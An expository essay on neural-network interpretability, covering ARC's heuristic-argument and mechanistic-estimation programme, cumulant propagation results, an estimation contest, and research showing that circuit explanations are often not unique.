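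This method checks every region by brute force. It works for a model with 10 parameters, but the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. If the number doubled with each layer, a network with 20 layers would have about a million regions. Even at 1 bit of surprise per region, the explanation would contain about a million bits. If that network had 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, its weights would hold only 32,000 bits, and training cannot have done more selection than that. A good explanation would therefore have to find patterns that cover many regions at once. ARC's researchers think they have more or less managed this for a model with 32 parameters, but not for one with 432.

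### The missing language

Mathematicians have exact rules for what counts as a proof, and a program can apply them. Nobody has written such rules for heuristic arguments, although number theorists have long used these arguments. Christiano and colleagues describe what is missing as a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and the estimate for X + Y should be the sum of the estimates for X and for Y. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six, and their own best attempt often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

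A selective choice of valid arguments can mislead even a good estimator. Suppose A is +1 while B and C are both −1, and the estimator starts by guessing 0 for each. If someone proves only that A is +1, the estimate of the sum moves from 0 to +1, further from the true value of −1.

Surprise accounting is also, as ARC says, an informal framework with many missing details. The count of 40 bits depends on decisions about what is surprising. For example, ARC counted zero bits for rescaling the neurons, because this gives an equivalent network whatever the weights are. That is reasonable, but someone has to make such decisions again for each explanation.

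One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* agreed that heuristic arguments are useful but saw only vague associations to support basing ARC's whole plan on them. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far and admitted that it had not fully answered it.

ARC has responded mainly by narrowing the problem. It now looks for methods that estimate the outputs of particular kinds of network at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, a goal it calls the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* (2025) concedes that "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but says ARC's researchers agree on its meaning well enough to guide their work. According to ARC, progress on such concrete problems has since clarified the larger picture. I think the narrower goal is an improvement because anyone can check whether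 a method meets it, although it postpones work on the general language.

The best outside defence of that language comes from Vaintrob, a former critic who spent about three months at ARC and left believing that it had confused two separate subjects, logic and statistics. Simple guesses often work in both, but Vaintrob did not think this meant that one theory covered them. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* explains why a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed Vaintrob's mind.

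Vaintrob asks what would count as a complete reason for a surprising fact about a circuit, such as that it always outputs 0. The reason may be logical. For example, the circuit might search for a counterexample to a theorem, and none exists. The reason may also be statistical. For example, the circuit might output 1 only if a scrambled 100-bit number comes out as all zeros, which has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for any one input. A single circuit can contain both kinds of component, so a full account of circuits needs a language that can describe both.

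This defence assumes that surprising behaviour usually has a reason that someone could find, and Vaintrob expects exceptions. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a behaviour from anyone without the key. Vaintrob also considers the twin prime example a distraction and thinks ARC's results so far are not exciting enough to show that the approach is productive. The defence therefore shows that ARC's question is sensible, but not that ARC can answer it. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2022 paper, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

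### Whether an explanation must be readable

People can follow the argument about the 10-parameter model, but ARC doesn't expect them to be able to follow arguments about large networks. In *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm takes the explanation as input and produces the estimate. ARC accepts that its approach, though "ambitious" and "mechanistic", is perhaps not "interpretability".

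One objection is that this replaces one unreadable object with another. If understanding a network means compressing it into something a person can take in, as Lillicrap and Kording hold, then a trillion-number explanation of a trillion-number network provides no understanding. It also seems odd to call something an explanation if it doesn't help anyone understand.

ARC replies that a good explanation would let a program deduce how accurate a network is and how that accuracy would change on different inputs. With the weights alone, the only way to find the accuracy is to run the network. Surprise accounting prevents an explanation from merely restating the behaviour, since every unexplained coincidence adds to the total surprise. A lookup table counts as a good explanation only if nothing shorter exists, as when a network has memorised a list of facts.

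Such an argument meets some of the older philosophical standards quite well. As in Hempel's model, it shows that the behaviour was to be expected, though as a best guess rather than a certainty. It also follows the direction of causation, from the weights to the outputs, so it avoids the objection that Hempel's model lets a shadow's length explain a flagpole's height. Christiano and colleagues claim only that such an argument is more like an explanation than a sample is. I would go a little further and call it an explanation, though it gives no person any understanding. The vault's owner would not need that understanding if a program could tell her whether the usual reason for the prediction applies today.

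Unreadability matters more for finding mistakes. Anyone who reads the argument about primes that differ by 1 can object that one of the two numbers is even. But if an argument about a network is unreadable, nobody can notice by reading it that two quantities presumed independent are linked. ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for such links, which a program would have to do for large networks.

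## Testing an explanation against random sampling

If nobody can read an explanation, people need another way to judge it. In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as its benchmark. Random sampling estimates a model's average output by running the model on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC counts an explanation as good enough if an algorithm that uses it estimates this average at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

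Random sampling is hard to match as a way to estimate a model's average output. Its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs, however large or complicated the model is. Suppose a model outputs 1 on 20% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so with 100 runs the expected squared error is 0.0016, which means a typical error of 4 percentage points.

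Sampling is nearly useless for events too rare to appear in the sample. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical program that inspects a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. A sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, using about 3 million runs in total.

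The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual inputs triggered all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. Ruling this out requires knowledge of the model's structure. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how likely a model is to fail catastrophically even if no test has produced a failure, and then to train the model to lower that estimate.

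### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always exists, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Stating it precisely takes some notation:

- *θ* is the network's parameters, and *M*(*θ*, *c*, *x*) is its output. Both *c* and *x* are random inputs, and *c* is called the *context*.
- *A*(*c*) is the average output over all *x* for a given context, and *V*(*c*) is the variance.
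- *π* is the explanation, and *G* is the *estimator*, the algorithm that uses *π* to estimate *A*(*c*).
- *ε* sets how much error is acceptable. Sampling with 1/*ε*² runs has an expected squared error of *ε*² times the variance, so *ε* = 0.1 corresponds to 100 runs and *ε* = 0.01 to 10,000.

The principle holds that for every network architecture there is an estimator *G*, and for every setting of the parameters *θ* there is an explanation *π*, such that for every *ε*:

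1. *π* is no longer than a constant multiple of *θ*.
2. *G* takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/*ε*² times.
3. The average over *c* of (*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − *A*(*c*))² is at most *ε*² times the average over *c* of *V*(*c*).
4. *G* is mechanistic.

A short explanation lets the estimator estimate at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. The same estimator has to work for every network with a given architecture, so any information specific to one network has to be in that network's explanation.

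Contexts prevent an explanation from simply stating the answer. Without them, the average output would be a single number, such as 0.42, and the explanation could consist of that number. The estimator would copy it and be perfectly accurate, even though the number explains nothing about the network. Let *c* be the plan the vault's owner is considering and *x* be everything else that varies, such as the lighting. Each plan has its own average output. If a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10³⁰ plans, too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list an answer for each. The explanation must be fixed before anyone draws a plan at random, so it must contain information that helps with plans in general.

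The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. ARC thinks requiring accuracy on every context would be too demanding, because a context could itself be a difficult program that the network then runs, and an explanation written in advance could not cover every such program. An estimator can therefore meet the standard and still be badly wrong about a few rare plans, possibly including the one that lets the thief in.

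ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy. If it has a structural cause, such as two gates that share an input, the explanation can include that cause. Otherwise it is due to chance, as when the circuit uses only the first 10 bits of its input and happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation can then include the fact that the other bits don't matter, and the estimator can check each combination.

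This example also shows why the principle is limited to matching sampling. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can check 512 different combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler with the same number of runs. Knowing the structure doesn't help much here, because most of what remains is chance. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

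### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The principle would be trivial without the fourth requirement, because the estimator could ignore the explanation and take samples. ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it deduces the average output from the network's structure rather than inferring it from examples.

Suppose a model takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and the only explanation available is a crude argument that its average output should be 0. The model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 tested outputs and leaves the rest at 0 when there is no structural reason to expect them to be similar.

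ARC believes that if a model always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, and that the estimator should return 1 only when someone supplies that explanation. Until then, the sampler's estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth, but the mechanistic estimator's error shows that the explanation is incomplete. If the estimator were allowed to generalise from the 100 runs, it would get the right answer without any explanation.

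As a rule of thumb, ARC treats an estimator as mechanistic if it avoids random sampling, though ARC admits this is not entirely correct. Because "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, an automated search cannot target mechanistic estimators directly.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find a formal substitute. After *N* runs, sampling has an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance. Adding up the errors after 1 run, 2 runs, 3 runs and so on gives *V* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which requires it to do slightly better than sampling. If so, AI systems could search for estimators with a finite total, and might find mechanistic ones that way.

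ARC found estimators with finite totals for several problems. After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, and ARC verified the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean. The substitute was also weak because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often beat sampling in the same way but are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues say that the counterexample does not disprove the matching sampling principle but makes them slightly less confident in it.

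The principle would be hard to refute. Even if every known method does worse than sampling on some network, a better one may still exist, and people can disagree about whether a successful method is mechanistic. The useful evidence therefore comes from particular kinds of network, where anyone can measure whether a given method matches sampling.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed estimator is *cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses the weights to work out how each layer's activations are distributed over random inputs, without running the network on any particular input.

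ARC has applied it to *multilayer perceptrons*, a simple kind of network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then usually applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The network's inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

*Cumulants* are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A covariance measures how much two values rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all 0.

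Here is the method on a tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*. The network calculates *d* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*y*) and outputs ReLU(*d*).

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Both *x* and *y* have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are independent.
2. Apply the first ReLU, which turns half of the values into 0. ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*y*) each have an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.
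3. Combine them using the weights, for which the rules are exact. The average of *d* is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and its variance is 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68.
4. Apply the last ReLU, treating *d* as Gaussian. A Gaussian with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.68 gives ReLU(*d*) an average of about 0.33.

The true answer is 0.28. The estimate is too high because *d* is not Gaussian. It is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, whenever *x* and *y* are both negative. The fourth-order cumulant of *d* captures part of this difference, and including it lowers the estimate to about 0.31.

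Each neuron in a wide network adds up hundreds of such terms, and a sum of many small random terms is close to Gaussian. The corrections therefore get smaller as the network gets wider. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that when the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network of width *n*, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*.

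Higher orders take much more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, but its table of second-order cumulants has about 65,000 entries, its third-order table about 17 million, and its fourth-order table about 4 billion. The researchers found a compact way to store the largest table at third order and above, which cuts the running time by a factor of about *n*.

They also had to treat a neuron's relation to itself differently from its relation to other neurons. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network widens, so approximating them roughly causes less error. A neuron's own variance does not shrink, and neither does the error from approximating it, so the method calculates such quantities more carefully. When they left out this step and a related correction, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

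### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on randomly initialised multilayer perceptrons. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², where *n* is the network's width, and their best algorithm needs time proportional to *n*/*ε*², so the algorithm is faster than sampling when the network is wide enough. The proof assumes that *ε* is small and that the network uses polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but the researchers expect the result to extend to other activation functions.

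Their experiments used ReLU. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. These are the results for networks 256 neurons wide:

| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling, for the same number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

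Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. The researchers changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 only if a value was above 3, and used networks that rarely output 1. For any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700, sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than guessing that the probability is 0. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. ARC wants mechanistic estimates for this kind of problem, since testers would not need them for a catastrophe they could easily find by sampling.

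A mechanistic estimate can also replace samples in training. The researchers trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two networks. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its algorithms with sampling by counting arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. A more basic limitation is that ARC does not know how to match sampling when the number of layers grows with the width, or when the width stays fixed and the permitted error shrinks towards zero.

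A network with random weights has also learned nothing for an explanation to describe, so *π* is empty. The same is true of the other problems ARC has solved to this standard. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that match sampling on tasks such as estimating what fraction of true-or-false settings satisfy a random list of logical conditions. These results show that deduction can compete with sampling, which was far from obvious, but they do not yet show that explanations of trained networks can do so.

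### A contest to beat sampling

In 2026 ARC invited others to improve on its algorithms through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

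The organisers have changed the shape of the networks during the contest. In the warm-up round, they were 256 neurons wide with 8 hidden layers, and the leading entries appeared to build on ARC's own third-order method. Phase 1 kept that width but had 32 layers. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

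Contestants' reports suggest that this happens because small errors in one layer's averages carry over to the next and accumulate in deep networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant compiled with the help of a language model, found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 in networks with 4 layers to 1.3 in networks with 32. A method that tracked only the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The census covers only published methods, so it leaves out those of the entrants at the top of the leaderboard, who had published nothing.

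Mechanistic estimates were still useful in combination with sampling. A sampler can also record the activations in an early layer, where the mechanistic estimate of the average is accurate. If the sampled activations average higher than this estimate, the sample is probably unrepresentative, and the program can adjust its final answer to compensate. One team reported that this reduced the variance of its estimates by a factor of 2.4. A Phase 2 entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), instead took a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on a mechanistic estimate and one quarter on sampling.

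For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the organisers did not appear to have announced the winners by early December. ARC offers a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling. A submission can therefore score well in the contest without providing a better explanation.

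The Phase 1 result is stronger evidence against ARC's current methods than against the principle, since the entrants had only weeks to work on a problem few people had studied. But it shows that the success on shallow networks was not typical, which matters because modern language models have dozens of layers.

### A trained network with 432 parameters

Training makes the problem harder because it can make a few high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low orders would miss them. The explanation could identify the high-order cumulants that the estimator should track. ARC has worked on a simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained. In this case, the explanation would contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. By November 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on an efficient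 way to turn these coefficients into an estimate, but had not finished.

ARC has also tried to explain small trained networks by hand. Its AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. For the 10-parameter network that picks the smaller of two numbers, the explanation predicts the error rate in a few operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. For a 32-parameter network that does the same kind of task with three numbers, ARC's explanation roughly matched sampling.

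The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one at a time, and must say which position holds the second-largest. It is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Suppose the network has read 3, 8 and 5 so far:

| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 8 |
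| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 6 | The same, but ignoring the second-latest number (the 8) | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| 1 | The same, but ignoring the third-latest number (the 3) | 8 − 5 = 3 |

The network can identify the second-largest number from these values. Leaving out the 3 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 8 lowers it to 5, so 8 is the largest number and 5 is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. It computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and is right 99% of the time.

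This is not yet an explanation by ARC's standard, though many researchers who look for human-readable parts would consider it good progress. It does not adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the approximation errors affect the final answer. The hand-built network shows that ARC understands a good way to do the task, but the trained network does it differently and makes more mistakes.

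Random sampling with 10,000 runs estimates an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is hard for a mechanistic method to match. A method could get that close once by luck, so ARC proposes adding random noise to the weights to create many versions of the network with different accuracies. The method is then judged by its average squared error across all of them.

ARC has published the network and challenged other researchers to match random sampling on it. An ordinary computer can run the network 10,000 times in a fraction of a second. Matching sampling is generally easier than full understanding as measured by surprise accounting, but ARC would still regard it as a major research breakthrough.

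## Does the evidence single out one mechanism?

Two networks can get the same answers by different methods. For example, the network that ARC built by hand to find the second-largest number works differently from the trained one. Researchers look inside a network to find out which method it uses. But suppose two explanations of one network contradict each other, and both correctly predict its outputs and the result of every intervention anyone has tried. Some researchers would say that one explanation is true and the tests are too weak to show which. Others doubt that there is always one true mechanism, and would choose the more useful explanation.

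### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can check every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits by testing every combination of neurons and connections with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that had to fit both the neuron's activations and the gates feeding into it. The circuits averaged 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

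Here is how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose neurons A and B feed into an output that adds them together:

| *x* | *y* | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count A as "true" when it is above 1.5, A computes "*y* but not *x*", B computes "*x* but not *y*", and the output combines them with OR. If we lower the threshold to 0.5, A computes XOR by itself. These are different algorithms, and both fit every activation.

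The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and searching the network for parts that could implement each one. They found 159 maps that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the list to one. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. Language models learn far more tasks but also have far more parts, so we cannot infer from these experiments how many explanations a language model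 has.

The counts also exaggerate the disagreement, because they include the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though a network may contain two working copies.

### Spare parts and accidental differences

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the smallest case of such redundancy. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone does not change the output, as in the toy vault model when both of its values were 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together therefore all pass the usual test of a circuit. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair but does not decide between A and B.

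If an experimenter sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Only the explanation with both neurons correctly predicts the results of all such interventions. So this network has one correct explanation, but the usual test was too weak to identify it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the pathways.

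Small language models contain similar redundancy. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* that leads through the main character, Simba, to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question, and the model answered "Simba". Other researchers had already changed an answer in this way by removing a group of neurons. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that in one model four neurons were enough to change the answer.

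Across three models, the full group of neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Two circuits can also have different connections and still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in the Pythia family of open language models. The task was always to copy a sequence, and only the frequency of the tokens changed. Much of the apparent specialisation of the circuits for rare and common tokens was an artefact of the search. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core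 shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that one task label may cover examples that a model handles by different mechanisms. Comparing two circuit diagrams does not show whether they differ because of the analysis or because the examples involve different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

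### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow arbitrarily flexible maps, they can match any network that does a task to any algorithm for that task. With such maps, causal abstraction can't rule out explanations that merely fit the outputs, as it was supposed to.

The proof relies on the fact that a flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. If each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, the map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the pattern, looks up the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and stores this value in a separate coordinate. After the experimenter swaps that coordinate with one from another input, the map looks up a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The swap therefore succeeds every time, whatever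 method the network normally uses.

The theorem assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions hold well enough in practice. The theorem also assumes that the network gives the right answers, but their experiments worked even when it didn't.

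In one experiment, Pythia models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights, which could not do the task. On the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects, the most flexible maps scored over 80% on an untrained network.

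However, these maps did badly on test sentences containing names that were absent from the sentences used to fit them. The maps for Alpaca's price check had generalised to new prices, while those for its untrained copy had not. Testing a map on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, though the theorem does not establish how much generalisation is enough.

### Allowing only simple maps

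The most direct reply is to ban flexible maps and allow only rotations, which can do little of the computation themselves. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

Restricting the search to linear maps is justified only if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some this way. If a language model also stored a variable non-linearly, a search limited to linear maps would miss it. Sutter and colleagues find the results for linear maps intuitively persuasive, but admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument.

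Simple maps can also find variables that a model does not use. Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations records the subject's gender, as −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. A second coordinate controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". The second coordinate is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so the model correctly writes "is" after each.

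Now an experimenter copies the woman's value into the man's sentence along a diagonal direction that mixes the two coordinates equally. The man's sentence moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". This makes it look as if the model uses plural verbs when the subject is a woman, although it never does so in normal use.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a variable a parasite feature. They found this one in a Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found one that researchers could easily have mistaken for a real mechanism. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model stores whether to carry, copying that variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their maps could make such changes in Llama-3.1-8B. But deleting the two directions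 that the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

The map had linked a direction that separates sums with and without carrying to another that shifts the answer by ten. The same method could also shift the answer by amounts that have nothing to do with carrying. Backup components might explain part of the small drop in accuracy, but the result is strong evidence against a carrying mechanism in those two directions. Plain rotations were less able to produce these effects, though the researchers proved that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

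### Comparing a network with a random one

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many places in the brain without correcting for matches that would arise by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights, and maps of the important parts of an image have looked plausible even after researchers scrambled the model that produced them. The paper proposes running the same analysis on random versions of the network and checking whether the real one does better. The probability of it beating all of 20 random versions by luck is at most 1 in 21, or about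 5%.

In one test, researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT, an early language model. The probe did better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 random versions of BERT did about as well, and no layer of the real model was reliably better. Even a random network passes on a lot of information about the words in its input, which a probe can use. BERT may well compute sentiment, but the probe's success is not evidence that it does. The same comparison can also favour the real model. When the researchers used a Pythia model's activations to predict where places are on a map, its final layers clearly beat the random versions.

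The replacement values in an experiment have to suit the claim being tested. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be on, and there was no sign that they held anything about a particular city. The zeroing result alone would have seemed to show that they help the model recall the capital.

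Real effects can also mislead researchers about the mechanism. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip that ran three video games. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one game. A neuroscientist who found such cells in a brain might call them "Donkey Kong cells", but each transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to Donkey Kong. We can tell that the experiment missed the mechanism because engineers already know how the chip works. A comparison with random chips would not have revealed the mistake.

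*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore goes beyond random comparisons and treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them. For the network with two copies of its input, researchers who run the usual circuit test should report that either neuron is enough.

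People who believe in a single true algorithm can accept this, because they also need evidence that singles it out. But researchers can still choose questions and candidates that favour the explanation they like. If they state their choices, readers can notice when this happens, though that doesn't establish which choices are right.

### Accepting several explanations

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true way to divide up a network, partly by analogy with biology. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one true level. On their view, when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones, the broad feature and the narrower ones may be useful for different purposes, though researchers often worry about which version is real.

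This answer works when one explanation fits inside another, as a cell fits inside an organism. It does not help with the XOR circuit, where two explanations at the same level conflict over what neuron A computes.

Describing a network at another level can sometimes show what competing explanations have in common. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders find different individual features, but that those features occupy the same larger spaces, much as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. If a claim depends only on the larger space, it doesn't matter which autoencoder's features are used to describe that space.

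But an explanation can also be stable because it is uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task but overlapped heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next.

### Asking whether two networks share an algorithm

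*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* asks a narrower question, which is whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it may be. Two algorithms count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The researchers estimate this in three steps:

1. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, so each variant should use the same algorithm as its original.
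2. They check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other network. Activations are similar if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other.
3. They turn the results into a score. If variants are closer to their own original only half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable and the score is 1. If variants are always closer to their own original, the score is 0.

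For example, if variants are closer to their own original in 18 of 20 comparisons, the score is 0.2.

The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

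If a small model and a large one score high, researchers can study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. But making the variants requires knowing which parts do not matter. For the language models, that knowledge came from published circuits. If a model has several valid circuits, the score may depend on which one the researchers used.

### From a promising unit to a mechanism

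Hu and colleagues set out five steps from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. The result of each step depends partly on how researchers measure it, and a single study may cover only some of the steps.

1. *Choose the unit.* Researchers should check whether a larger or smaller unit explains the behaviour better.
2. *Check that the model uses the information.* Language models can represent grammatical properties that their task does not require, so a successful probe is not enough. Researchers should change the information and see whether later computation changes as expected.
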